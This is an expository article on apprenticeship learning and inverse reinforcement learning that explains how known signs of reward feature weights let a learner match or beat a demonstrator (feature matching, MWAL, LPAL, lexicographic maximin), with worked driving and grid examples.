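# Known-sign and monotonicity constraints on reward feature weights

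## Reward features, their weights and what it means to know a sign

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to act so as to maximise a numerical signal called the reward. For many tasks, nobody can write the reward down. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain the behaviour of a demonstrator, a person or program that already performs the task. Apprenticeship learning aims only to find a way of acting that is at least as good as the demonstrator's, even though the reward stays unknown.

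In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wrote that they could drive competently on a highway but did not believe they could specify a reward for driving well, since that would mean putting an exact weight on everything a driver cares about. Listing those things is much easier, and for most of them it is also easy to tell whether more is better or worse. Other things being equal, speed is good and collisions are bad. A learner that knows the signs of the weights but not their sizes can sometimes do better than its demonstrator.

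### The driving task in symbols

Reward features, written φ, are measurable properties of a situation on which the reward is assumed to depend. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire) uses a small simulated highway in which a car moves through random traffic on three lanes. In a later simulator of the same design, described in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008), the learner can move left, move right, drive faster or drive slower. Three features describe each moment. The speed feature is 1/2, 3/4 or 1 for the three possible speeds. The collision feature is 0 if the car touches another car and 1/2 otherwise, and the off-road feature is 0 if the car is on the grass and 1/2 otherwise.

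The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (here the car's lane and speed and the positions of the other cars), a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, and a reward for each state. A policy, written π, is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. Syed and colleagues set γ to 0.9, so a reward ten steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.35, and a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

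The linear assumption is that the reward of a state s is a weighted sum of its features:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

Each feature weight w_i tells how much feature i adds to the reward or takes from it. The value of a policy is its expected discounted total of reward. Since the weights are constants, they come out of both the sum over time and the expectation:

V(π) = E[Σ γ^t w·φ(s_t)] = w·E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t)] = w·μ(π)

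The vector μ(π) holds the feature expectations, the expected discounted total of each feature when the learner follows π. If the reward is linear in the features, two policies with the same μ have the same value whatever the weights are.

Suppose a careful driver keeps to the lowest speed and never touches another car or the grass. With γ = 0.9, the feature expectations for speed, collision and off-road, in that order, are (5, 5, 5). A fast driver stays at top speed and on the road but spends 40% of the discounted time in contact with other cars, which gives (10, 3, 5). Under the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), the careful driver earns 5 and the fast one 4.8. Under (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the careful driver earns 5 and the fast one 6.2. The ranking therefore depends on the weights, which the learner does not have.

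### Why demonstrations leave the weights open

Watching the demonstrator for longer does not fully solve this. Ng and Russell introduced the word "degeneracy" for the difficulty in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). A large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal. That set includes a reward of zero everywhere, because it makes every policy optimal (*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, 2026). Cao, Cohen and Szpruch stress in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the problem persists even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. A linear formula reduces the ambiguity but does not always remove it. For a demonstrator who picks better actions more often but not always, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the weights remain undetermined in exactly those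 directions in which they can move without changing the optimal behaviour.

*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) illustrates the point with a small grid that has two features, one for white cells and one for shaded cells. The demonstrator walks to an exit and goes around a shaded region on the way. Heading for the exit shows that neither weight is positive, since otherwise the demonstrator would do better to stay on the grid and keep collecting reward. The detour shows that shaded cells are no better than white ones. The walk shows nothing more about the weights, so −1 for white and −2 for shaded fit it, and so do −1 and −200. In another grid, the learner might have to choose between crossing one shaded cell and going around through four white ones. Ignoring discounting, the first pair of weights favours crossing, with a total reward of −2 against −4, while the second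 favours the detour, with −4 against −200.

### Feature matching

Abbeel and Ng avoided the problem by giving up on the weights. If a learner's policy has nearly the same feature expectations as the demonstrator's policy π_E, its value must be nearly the same too, for any weights of limited size:

|V(π) − V(π_E)| = |w·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε

Here μ_E is the vector of the demonstrator's feature expectations, and ε is the remaining distance between the two vectors. The last step holds because Abbeel and Ng assume that the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1. Learning a policy with this property is called feature matching. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), matching is enough for imitation but does not identify the weights.

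Their algorithm builds a list of policies, starting with an arbitrary one. It looks for the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy on the list by the widest margin. If that margin is at most ε, the algorithm stops. Otherwise, it computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list and searches again. The learner can then mix the policies by picking one at random at the start and following it throughout, with probabilities chosen to bring the mixture's feature expectations as close as possible to μ_E.

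The learner estimates μ_E by averaging over recorded trajectories. Abbeel and Ng prove that m ≥ (2k/(ε(1 − γ))²) ln(2k/δ) recordings suffice for k features, a tolerance of ε and a failure probability of δ. For three features, γ = 0.9, a tolerance of 1 on a scale where no policy can earn more than 10, and 95% confidence, that comes to about 2,900 recordings. This is a worst-case figure. In their driving simulator, the learner picked up each driving style from a single two-minute demonstration, though they judged this by eye because they had no true reward to score against.

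Abbeel and Ng state their theorem as a lower limit, that the learner does at most ε worse than the demonstrator. But the inequality bounds the absolute difference, so it also limits how much better the learner can do. Syed and Schapire point out that the learner will do almost as well as the demonstrator, but also "almost as badly". Abbeel and Ng's experiments show this deliberately, because they wanted to see whether the algorithm could reproduce unsafe driving as readily as safe driving. One of the two researchers drove in five styles. The table gives the demonstrator's and the learner's feature expectations for collisions, scaled so that the lane features add up to one, and the weight on collisions used to find the learned policy.

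| Demonstrated style | Demonstrator's collisions | Learner's collisions | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid other cars, prefer the right lane | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | −0.0767 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | +0.2340 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | −0.1056 |
| Off the road on the right, returning to hit cars | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | +0.1079 |
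| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | +0.0094 |

The sign of the collision weight depends on the demonstration. In the last row it is slightly positive, although the driver was not trying to hit anyone and crashed only as a result of staying in lane. Abbeel and Ng say that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights, so one should not read much into a value that small. Still, a learner with no prior knowledge that collisions are bad has no reason to treat them as accidental.

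Matching also depends on the units of the features. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) calls known feature scaling a hidden assumption of the method. Measuring speed in kilometres per hour instead of metres per second makes a gap in speed 3.6 times as large relative to a gap in collisions, so the algorithm puts more emphasis on closing the speed gap.

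### What a sign constraint adds

A sign constraint is the assumption that a feature's weight is non-negative, or that it is non-positive. The weight can be zero in either case, so the constraint on collisions means that a collision never increases the reward but may leave it unchanged.

For convenience, every weight can be made non-negative by replacing φ_i with −φ_i and w_i with −w_i for each undesirable feature, which leaves their product and the reward unchanged. Syed and Schapire's collision feature follows this convention but adds a constant, so that contact scores 0 and no contact scores 1/2. In a task that never ends, the constant is harmless because it adds the same amount to the value of every policy. In a task that can end early, like the walk to the exit, it would reward the learner for every step it stayed, so plain negation is safer.

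The weights also need a scale, because multiplying the reward by a positive constant does not change which policy is best (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*). One can therefore divide non-negative weights by their sum so that they add up to 1. For the driving task, the possible weight vectors form a triangle whose corners put all the weight on speed, collisions or the grass. This scaling also rules out the all-zero reward. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, use costs to minimise instead of rewards and describe such weighted averages as one of the two main classes of function in the field, the other being linear combinations in general.

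The effect on the learner is easiest to see in a formula that Zahavy and colleagues use for both cases. The learner looks for the policy that does best against the demonstrator under the least favourable weights in some permitted set W:

max over π of min over w in W of [w·μ(π) − w·μ_E]

If W contains every vector of length at most 1, the least favourable weights point opposite to the gap between μ(π) and μ_E, and the learner's loss equals the length of that gap. Even a surplus of safety can increase the loss, because the demonstrator's weight on safety could be negative. The learner does best by closing the gap, which is feature matching. If W contains only non-negative weights, a surplus on a feature can never increase the learner's loss, so the learner is free to outperform the demonstrator. Syed and his co-authors developed two methods that use this property, one with multiplicative weights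 and one with linear programming.

However, someone must get the signs right beforehand. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) lists this among the "critical and limiting assumptions" of the linear-programming method, and its experiments use a variant that doesn't need the signs. Syed and Schapire had already suggested including both a feature and its negation when the sign of its weight is in doubt. The two non-negative weights can then combine to a net weight of either sign, so the learner again has to match the demonstrator on that feature.

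How much the learner gains from knowing the signs also depends on the features. Syed and colleagues describe two extreme cases. If there is a single feature and its weight must be 1, the reward is fully known and the learner has nothing left to learn from a demonstrator. If each state-action pair has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 elsewhere, knowing that the weights are non-negative gives essentially no information about which policies are better. Most of the prior knowledge is therefore in the choice of features, which Junca and Leiva call generally nontrivial.

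### Monotonicity, dominance and trade-offs

A sign constraint assumes that the reward is linear in the features, because otherwise there is no weight to have a sign. Monotonicity is the weaker assumption that the reward, linear or not, never falls when a desirable feature rises and the others stay fixed. Every linear reward with non-negative weights is monotone. If the features can vary separately, every monotone linear reward also has non-negative weights, because raising feature i by one unit changes the reward by w_i. But many monotone rewards are not linear, such as speed multiplied by the collision number, which gives no reward for speed during a crash.

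One behaviour Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every feature, given each feature's assumed sign. Most definitions also require it to be strictly better on at least one feature. If every entry of μ(π) is at least as large as the matching entry of μ_E, then w·μ(π) is at least w·μ_E for all non-negative weights w, so under the sign constraints the learner is no worse than the demonstrator whatever the true weights are.

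Under monotonicity alone that inference can fail, because totals don't show which features occurred together. For example, under the multiplied reward, driver A might spend half the time at top speed in contact with other cars and half at medium speed without contact, while driver B spends half the time at top speed without contact and half at the lowest speed in contact. Their average collision numbers are both 1/4, and A's average speed number is higher (7/8 against 3/4), so A dominates B on totals. But A earns 3/16 per step on average and B earns 1/4. For a monotone reward of unknown form, dominance is reliable if it holds moment by moment, or if the reward is a function of the totals.

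Under either assumption, the learner still does not know how features trade off. Neither the careful driver with (5, 5, 5) nor the fast one with (10, 3, 5) dominates the other. The fast driver is better exactly when five times the speed weight exceeds twice the collision weight. Non-negative weights that sum to 1 allow either result, including a reward with all the weight on speed and none on collisions. Monotonicity leaves more possibilities open, because a nonlinear reward need not have a single exchange rate between speed and collisions. How much speed makes up for a crash may depend on how fast the car is already going.

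## How known signs let a learner beat its demonstrator

Syed and Schapire deal with the missing exchange rate between speed and collisions by preparing for the one that suits the learner least. They treat the problem as a game in which the learner picks a policy and an imaginary adversary picks the feature weights. The adversary has to respect the signs, so it may choose any non-negative weights that sum to 1. The payoff is the learner's gain over the demonstrator, which the learner tries to make large and the adversary tries to make small:

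v* = max over π of min over w of [w·μ(π) − w·μ_E]

The number v* is the game value, and a policy that reaches it is a maximin policy.

The adversary's half of the game is easy to solve. For a fixed policy, the expression in brackets is a weighted average of the gains on the separate features, and it is smallest when all the weight sits on the smallest gain. So the game value is also

v* = max over π of min over i of [μ_i(π) − μ_E,i]

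The learner can therefore ignore the weights and maximize its smallest gain over the demonstrator on any feature. If the signs are right, the adversary could have picked the true weights, so a maximin policy earns at least V(π_E) + v*. This bound holds however good or bad the demonstrator is.

Like Abbeel and Ng, Syed and Schapire let the learner use a mixed policy, which picks one policy at random at the start. Their learner picks among deterministic policies, which take a fixed action in each state. The game can then be written as a table with a row for each feature and a column for each deterministic policy, where each entry is that policy's gain on that feature.

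### When the game value is positive

The game value is never negative. The shortest argument, which Syed and colleagues give, is that the learner could always copy the demonstrator and gain exactly zero on every feature. In Syed and Schapire's version this needs more care, because the demonstrator may randomise within a state and so may not be a mixture of deterministic policies in any obvious way. They use von Neumann's minimax theorem, which says that in such a game the order of moves doesn't matter:

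v* = min over w of max over π of [w·μ(π) − w·μ_E]

Here the adversary commits to its weights before the learner moves, so the learner faces an ordinary problem with a known reward. Such a problem always has a deterministic optimal policy, which does at least as well as the demonstrator.

The inner maximum in the reversed formula is the demonstrator's regret under the weights w, meaning how much less the demonstrator earns than the best policy for that reward. The game value is the smallest such regret over all permitted weights, so it is zero if the demonstrator is optimal for at least one permitted set of weights and positive otherwise. Equivalently, it is positive exactly when some policy, possibly a mixed one, has a higher total than the demonstrator on every feature.

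So the learner is guaranteed to beat the demonstrator only if no permitted weights make the demonstrator's behaviour optimal. If a driver cares only about speed and is very good at going fast, v* is zero, however many cars he hits. The learner may still do better than this driver, as the next sections show, but a v* of zero guarantees only that it will do no worse.

### A worked example

Suppose the demonstrator's feature expectations for speed and safety are (4, 3). The learner can copy the demonstrator or choose policy A, with (6, 4), B, with (8, 1), or C, with (3, 5). Subtracting (4, 3) from each policy's feature expectations gives the game table.

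| Gain over the demonstrator | A | B | C | Copy the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| Safety | 1 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Smallest gain | 1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

A dominates the demonstrator and guarantees a gain of 1, but it gains less than C on safety. If the learner follows A with probability p and C otherwise, its gain on speed is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 and its gain on safety is p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p. Both gains are 1.25 at p = 3/4, where the mixture's feature expectations are (5.25, 4.25).

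No other mixture guarantees more. If the adversary puts a weight of 1/4 on speed and 3/4 on safety, A gains 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25, C gains −0.25 + 1.5 = 1.25, B gains 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and copying the demonstrator gains 0. No policy gains more than 1.25 under these weights, so no mixture does either. The game value is therefore 1.25, and (1/4, 3/4) are the worst-case weights.

v* is also the demonstrator's lowest regret, 1.25, as the weight on speed varies from 0 to 1. C is the best policy up to a speed weight of 1/4, and over that range the regret falls from 2 to 1.25. A is best from 1/4 to 3/5, where the regret climbs to 1.6. From 3/5 onwards B is best, and the regret rises to 4.

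Feature matching would bring the learner back to (4, 3). The maximin mixture gains 1.25 over the demonstrator for every permitted set of weights, because it gains equally on both features. But if only speed counts, this cautious choice gains less than B, which gains 4.

### Solving the game with multiplicative weights

In a real problem, the table is too large to write down. With 4 actions and 100 states, there are 4^100 deterministic policies, so the table has about 10^60 columns. Syed and Schapire adapt a method by Freund and Schapire that solves a game without listing its columns. The method only has to find the best column against given weights and compute that column's entries. For a Markov decision process, these are the standard tasks of finding an optimal policy for a known reward and computing that policy's feature expectations.

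They call the algorithm MWAL, for multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning. With k features and T rounds, its eleven lines do the following.

- Line 1 takes the decision process without its reward, the features (scaled to lie between −1 and 1) and an estimate of the demonstrator's feature expectations, averaged from m recorded trajectories.
- Line 2 sets a constant β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)), which is slightly below 1 when T is large.
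- Line 3 defines a rescaled gain, ((1 − γ)(μ_i − μ_E,i) + 2)/4. With γ = 0.9, a gain lies between −20 and 20, so the rescaled gain lies between 0 and 1.
- Line 4 gives every feature a weight of 1.
- Lines 5 and 10 open and close a loop that runs T times.
- Line 6 divides the weights by their sum.
- Line 7 finds a policy that is optimal, or nearly so, for the reward w·φ(s) with the current weights.
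- Line 8 computes that policy's feature expectations, again exactly or nearly so.
- Line 9 multiplies each feature's weight by β raised to the power of the rescaled gain on that feature.
- Line 11 returns the mixed policy that draws one of the T policies with equal probability.

Since β is below 1, line 9 shrinks the weight most for features on which the latest policy did well. Features on which it did worse gain relative weight, so they count more in choosing the next policy.

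The example shows how this leads to the right mixture. With γ = 0.9 and T = 10,000, the weights start at (1/2, 1/2), where A is the best policy. Because A gains more on speed than on safety, the weight on speed shrinks each round. After about 3,750 rounds it reaches 1/4, where C becomes as good as A. One round of C moves the weights back as far as three rounds of A move them forward, so from then on the algorithm plays C once for every three rounds of A. Over all 10,000 rounds it plays A 84% of the time and C 16%, which gives gains of 1.53 on speed and 1.16 on safety. The guaranteed gain is 1.16 instead of 1.25 because of the long opening stretch of A, which takes up a smaller share of the rounds as T grows.

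The proof of the general guarantee uses one property of the update in line 9. Over T rounds, the changing weights hold the learner's average gain down almost as well as the best fixed weights could have done in hindsight. Write r for the difference, w_t and π_t for the weights and the policy in round t, and ψ for the final mixture. Leaving the other approximations aside,

v* ≤ average over t of [w_t·μ(π_t) − w_t·μ_E] ≤ min over w of [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E] + r ≤ V(ψ) − V(π_E) + r

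The first inequality holds because π_t is the best reply to w_t, and by the reversed formula a best reply gains at least v*. The second follows from the property of the updates and because ψ's feature expectations are the average of those of the π_t. The third holds because the true weights are among the permitted ones. As T grows, r shrinks in proportion to √(ln k / T)/(1 − γ).

Syed and Schapire's theorem adds the errors from estimation and approximation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner achieves

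V(learner) ≥ V(demonstrator) + v* − ε

provided that T ≥ 9 ln k / (2(ε′(1 − γ))²) and m ≥ 2 ln(2k/δ) / (ε′(1 − γ))². To get ε′, subtract the other errors from ε and divide by 3. Those errors come from planning (line 7), from computing feature expectations (line 8), from cutting the recordings off at a finite length, and from the linear formula itself, if no permitted weights reproduce the true reward exactly. This last error enters multiplied by 2/(1 − γ), which is 20 for γ = 0.9. A formula that misses the reward by 0.05 in some state can therefore use up a tolerance of 1 by itself.

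Unlike Abbeel and Ng's bound, this one doesn't limit how far the learner can outperform the demonstrator. MWAL also needs fewer rounds, on the order of ln k for k features, where feature matching needs k ln k. Going from 10 features to 1,000 triples ln k but multiplies k ln k by 300. Each round takes the same computation in both methods, since both find an optimal policy and compute its feature expectations. MWAL's last step is simpler because it weights all policies equally, whereas the version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm that Syed and Schapire compare it with solves a quadratic program to find the mixing probabilities.

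With three features, γ = 0.9, a tolerance of 1, 95% confidence and no other errors, the theorem calls for about 4,450 rounds and 8,600 recordings. Abbeel and Ng's formula calls for 2,900 recordings in the same case, and MWAL's calls for fewer only when there are more than nine features. Syed and Schapire do not count needing fewer recordings as an advantage of MWAL, since they believe, citing a personal communication from Abbeel, that the same analysis works for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

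Someone who would rather not use a lottery can look for a single policy in the mixture. Syed and Schapire point out that at least one must satisfy the guarantee by itself, since an average cannot exceed all of its terms, but the learner doesn't know which one. In the example, A gains at least 1.25 if the weight on speed is 1/4 or more, and C does if that weight is 1/4 or less.

### Learning without a demonstrator, or without a model

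Without demonstrations, the same algorithm runs with μ_E set to zero. It looks for the policy that maximizes the smallest feature total, and the guarantee becomes V(learner) ≥ v* − ε, where v* is now that maximum.

In the example, this changes the mixture to half A and half C, with feature expectations of (4.5, 4.5). These exceed the demonstrator's (4, 3) by 0.5 and 1.5, so the learner can now be sure of beating this demonstrator by only 0.5 instead of 1.25. The learner uses the demonstrator's totals to find where improvement is needed, not to copy them. Subtracting those totals also cancels any constant added to a feature. Without a demonstrator, such a constant can change which total is smallest and therefore which policy the algorithm chooses.

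Everything so far assumes that the learner knows the probabilities of moving from state to state. Syed and Schapire sketch a method for when it doesn't. The learner estimates the probabilities from recordings of the demonstrator, trusts the estimates only for state-action pairs that the demonstrator visited often, and assumes that every other pair leads to a special "dead state". The number of recordings required grows with the cube of the number of states. The method presumably also leaves less room to improve on the demonstrator, since the learner has little reason to try anything that the demonstrator rarely did.

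### A linear program and a single policy

Syed and colleagues found a more direct way to solve the same game. It uses the occupancy measure x(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. A policy's value is a complicated function of its action probabilities, because an action now affects which states come later. But it is a simple sum in terms of x:

μ_i(π) = Σ φ_i(s) x(s, a), summed over all states and actions

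Each feature total is therefore linear in x, and so is the smallest-gain problem, once one knows which x are possible. Their algorithm, LPAL (linear programming apprenticeship learning), solves this program:

maximise B, subject to

B ≤ Σ φ_i(s) x(s, a) − μ_E,i for every feature i

Σ_a x(s, a) = d(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′) for every state s

x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action

Here d(s) is the probability of starting in state s, and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability of reaching s after taking action a′ in state s′. The first constraint keeps B at or below every feature's gain, so the largest possible B is v*. The second, the flow constraint, makes the discounted number of visits to a state equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted number of later arrivals. With 100 states, 4 actions and 3 features, the program has 401 variables, while the game table has about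 10^60 columns.

Every policy's occupancy measure satisfies the flow constraints. The converse is less obvious, and Syed and colleagues prove it. Any x that satisfies the constraints is the occupancy measure of the policy that takes action a in state s with probability

π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σ_a′ x(s, a′)

Once the policy is fixed, the constraints form a system of linear equations with only one solution. The policy's true occupancy measure solves this system, so x must be that measure. LPAL therefore returns a stationary policy, one whose action probabilities depend only on the current state, and the learner doesn't have to pick among policies at random at the start. If each estimate of the demonstrator's totals is off by at most ε, the guaranteed gain shrinks by at most 2ε.

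The same formula turns any mixed policy into a stationary one. Suppose a task starts in state 1, policy P stays there forever, and policy Q moves to state 2 at once and stays there. With γ = 0.9, P's occupancy measure is 10 for staying in state 1. Q's is 1 for leaving state 1 and 9 for state 2. A fair coin toss between P and Q averages these to 5 for staying, 0.5 for leaving and 4.5 for state 2. The matching stationary policy stays in state 1 with probability 5/5.5, or 10/11, at each step. Its expected discounted time in state 1 is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 10/11) = 5.5, which equals the mixed policy's total of 5 + 0.5. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities instead would make it leave state 1 with probability 1/2 at each step, and its discounted time there would be only about 1.8.

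The converted stationary policy has the same occupancy measure as the mixture, so it has the same value for any reward that depends on states and actions, even an unknown or nonlinear one. Their trajectories can still look quite different. The mixture either never leaves state 1 or leaves immediately, while the stationary policy usually stays for some steps and then leaves.

Syed and colleagues added this conversion to MWAL to get a third algorithm, MWAL-Dual, which has MWAL's guarantee and returns a stationary policy. LPAL was by far the fastest of the three in their gridworld tests. But LPAL needs an explicit description of the environment, while MWAL can use almost any existing reinforcement learning algorithm for its planning step, as Syed (2010) stresses in *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards*.

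### Breaking ties between maximin policies

MWAL and LPAL have the same guarantee but don't always return equally good policies. Syed and colleagues compared them in a driving simulator with demonstrators who were each optimal for one feature and mediocre on the others. When they drew the true weights at random, MWAL's policies did better than LPAL's. They described this as LPAL failing to break ties between policies that are all better than the demonstrator.

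The fast driver with feature expectations (10, 3, 5) for speed, collisions and off-road shows how ties arise. No policy can have a speed total above 10, so the smallest gain is at most zero. Copying the driver gives gains of (0, 0, 0), so v* = 0. A policy that keeps the same speed but spends only 20% of the time in contact with other cars, instead of 40%, has gains of (0, 1, 0). Its smallest gain is also zero, so the maximin criterion ranks the two policies equally, even though the second is better for any weights that give collisions a positive weight. LPAL may return either, because it maximises only B.

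A lexicographic maximin policy settles such ties. It makes the smallest gain as large as possible, then does the same for the second-smallest gain among the policies that remain tied, and so on. The safer fast driver's gains, sorted from smallest to largest, are (0, 0, 1), which beats (0, 0, 0) at the third place. Syed proves that such a policy always exists and that all such policies have the same gain on each feature.

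He motivates the idea by noting that a plain maximin strategy is ideal against an opponent who always finds the most damaging reply, but may miss chances when the opponent makes mistakes. This seems a good fit for apprenticeship learning, where the "opponent" is the true weights and nothing suggests that they were chosen to harm the learner.

MWAL tends towards lexicographic maximin policies. After many rounds, a feature's weight depends on its average gain so far, so the weakest feature has the most weight, the second-weakest has the next most, and so on. A best reply to these weights prioritizes the weakest feature without ignoring the rest. Syed and Schapire's driving test without a demonstrator fits this account. The speed feature is never below 1/2 and the other two are never above 1/2, so every policy that avoids all collisions and the grass has the same smallest feature total, whatever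 its speed. MWAL nevertheless returned a policy that drives as fast as it can without risking a collision or the grass.

However, this tendency does not always hold. Syed gives a family of games in which the multiplicative-weights method never reaches the lexicographic solution. The following game is one of them, with its payoffs interpreted as gains over a demonstrator.

| Gain | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 |
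|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Feature 2 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Feature 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

An equal mixture of policies 1 and 2 gains (0.40, 0.40, 0.80), and an equal mixture of 3 and 4 gains (0.40, 0.40, 0.40). Both are maximin, and the first is clearly better. But as the algorithm runs, the weight on feature 3 soon becomes negligible, while the weights on features 1 and 2 keep oscillating. Whenever feature 1 has slightly more weight than feature 2, policy 3 is a better reply than policy 1, because it gains a bit more on feature 1 and its loss on feature 3 hardly matters. Likewise, policy 4 is a better reply than policy 2 when feature 2 has more weight. The average gain on feature 3 stays at least 0.30 below what it could be, no matter how long the algorithm runs.

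Syed offers two ways around this. The first applies when the gains of the lexicographic solution are all different and β is close enough to 1. The policies that the algorithm produces then converge to that solution, so after enough rounds the last policy alone gains at least v* and the learner needs no mixture. This condition is demanding because it implies that a single deterministic policy is already lexicographic maximin. The example with A, B and C fails it because its two gains are both 1.25, and the algorithm's last policy will be A or C depending on when it stops. The second way is to change the algorithm so that it always mixes a fixed share λ of equal weights into the current ones, which keeps every feature's weight from falling to nearly zero. Syed proves that this solves the problem for the games in his family, up to an error that depends on λ and the number of rounds, but he does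 not prove it for every game.

He then speculates that the lexicographic tendency explains MWAL's advantage over LPAL in the driving simulator. This is plausible because each of those demonstrators was optimal for some permitted weights, so v* is zero and any gain the learner makes has to come from breaking ties well. However, nobody checked whether MWAL's policies in those tests were lexicographic maximin.

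Lexicographic policies are also less sensitive to changes of units. If a change of units multiplies the gains on features 1 and 2 in the table by 1.5, the mixture of policies 1 and 2 gains (0.60, 0.60, 0.80) and the mixture of 3 and 4 gains (0.60, 0.60, 0.40), so the second mixture is no longer maximin. Syed proves that a lexicographic maximin policy remains maximin after a change of units, provided that the gains tied for smallest all change in the same way and the other gains stay above them.

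There is no such protection when the tied features change differently. In the earlier example, suppose speed is measured in units half as large, which doubles every speed number. The gains of A become (4, 1) and those of C become (−2, 2). The maximin mixture is now 4/7 A and 3/7 C, and in the old units its feature expectations are about (4.71, 4.43) instead of (5.25, 4.25). The learner drives more slowly because its speed gains now look larger, which makes the smallest gain easier to raise through safety. The learner is still certain to beat the demonstrator, but how its gain is split between speed and safety depends on the features' units.

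### Prior beliefs about the size of costs

Signs are a crude kind of prior knowledge. Someone designing a learner may also have a rough idea of the numbers, and Junca and Leiva show how to use it. They start from a guess ĉ, which gives a cost to every state-action pair, and look for costs c that make the following sum as small as possible:

α‖c − ĉ‖² + [demonstrator's total cost under c − lowest possible total cost under c]

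The bracketed term is the demonstrator's regret if the true costs were c. The weight α ≥ 0 sets how much the guess counts relative to the demonstrations. The learner then follows an optimal policy for the resulting costs.

When α = 0 and costs must be weighted averages of known cost vectors, this is the earlier problem of finding the weights that make the demonstrator look best. Junca and Leiva instead allow any costs between −1 and 1. The guess then matters more, because the all-zero cost is allowed again and would be a perfect solution for α = 0.

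They tried the method on a shop that orders stock for a single product. A unit costs 3 to order and 0.5 to hold, and sells for 15. The demonstrator behaves as if these values were 5, 8 and 15, and therefore keeps too little stock. Starting from a guess of 4, 2 and 14, with α = 0.1, the learner arrived at the optimal policy except at the five highest stock levels, where it ordered one or two units. The values it inferred corresponded to 3.4, 2.3 and 14.1. The inferred holding cost is further from the true one than the guess was, as one would expect when the demonstrator acts as if holding stock were very expensive.

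In another test, the learner received an optimal demonstrator and increasingly wrong guesses, with errors of up to 100% in each number. The inferred costs moved further from the truth as the guess got worse. An error of up to 100% leaves each number between zero and twice its true value, so these tests never gave the learner a number with the wrong sign.

A guess of this kind acts as a soft constraint. The sign constraint rules out some weights entirely, while here the adversary can pick any costs but is penalized for moving away from ĉ. The min-max form of Junca and Leiva's problem implies that, at the exact solution, the learner's true cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most α‖c_true − ĉ‖². The learner therefore does no worse than the demonstrator if the guess is exactly right, but can do worse if it is wrong, especially when α is large. The method also takes more computation. For α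 above zero, Junca and Leiva's bound on the number of iterations grows with the cube of the number of states and the square of the number of actions.

A learner can combine both kinds of knowledge by keeping the weights non-negative and adding a penalty of α‖w − ŵ‖² for moving away from a guess ŵ. In the example with A, B and C, if the guess is equal weights, the learner's best mixture follows A with probability (3 + α)/4 and C otherwise for α between 0 and 1, and follows A alone from α = 1 onwards. If the guess is right, A gains 1.5 over the demonstrator, compared with 1.25 for the cautious mixture. If only safety matters, A gains 1.

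## How much uncertainty about the weights known signs remove

A learner that knows the sign of every weight can rule out almost all the rewards it would otherwise have to consider. The remaining rewards can still differ sharply in which behaviour they rank best, so how much uncertainty the signs remove depends on how it is measured. The calculations below measure it using the weights themselves, comparisons between behaviours, the gain that a learner can guarantee, and the number of reward ratings that signs save.

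### Volume and angle

The overall scale of the weights doesn't matter, so the learner only has to find a direction in a space with one axis per feature. If it starts out treating every direction as equally likely, each known sign halves the remaining possibilities, and k known signs leave 1/2^k of them. That is a quarter for two signs, an eighth for three and about one in a million for twenty.

Knowing the signs of all twenty weights in a reward rules out all but about a millionth of the possible directions, but the widest angle between two possible directions only falls from 180 degrees to 90. For example, a reward with all its weight on speed and one with all its weight on safety both have the right signs, and they are 90 degrees apart.

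The average case is more encouraging. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Without known signs, two random directions have an average cosine of 0. The table covers the case where all weights are known to be non-negative. Its last two columns are for a learner that guesses that all the weights are equal.

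| Features | Share of directions left | Average cosine of two permitted directions | Average cosine of equal weights with a permitted direction | Lowest possible cosine of equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| Very many | near 0 | 0.64 | 0.80 | near 0 |

With many features, a random permitted direction looks like a list of absolute values of independent standard normal draws. Its cosine with equal weights is the mean of those values divided by their root mean square, which is about √(2/π), or 0.80. Guessing equal weights is therefore decent on average even with hundreds of features, but almost worthless if a single feature carries all the weight.

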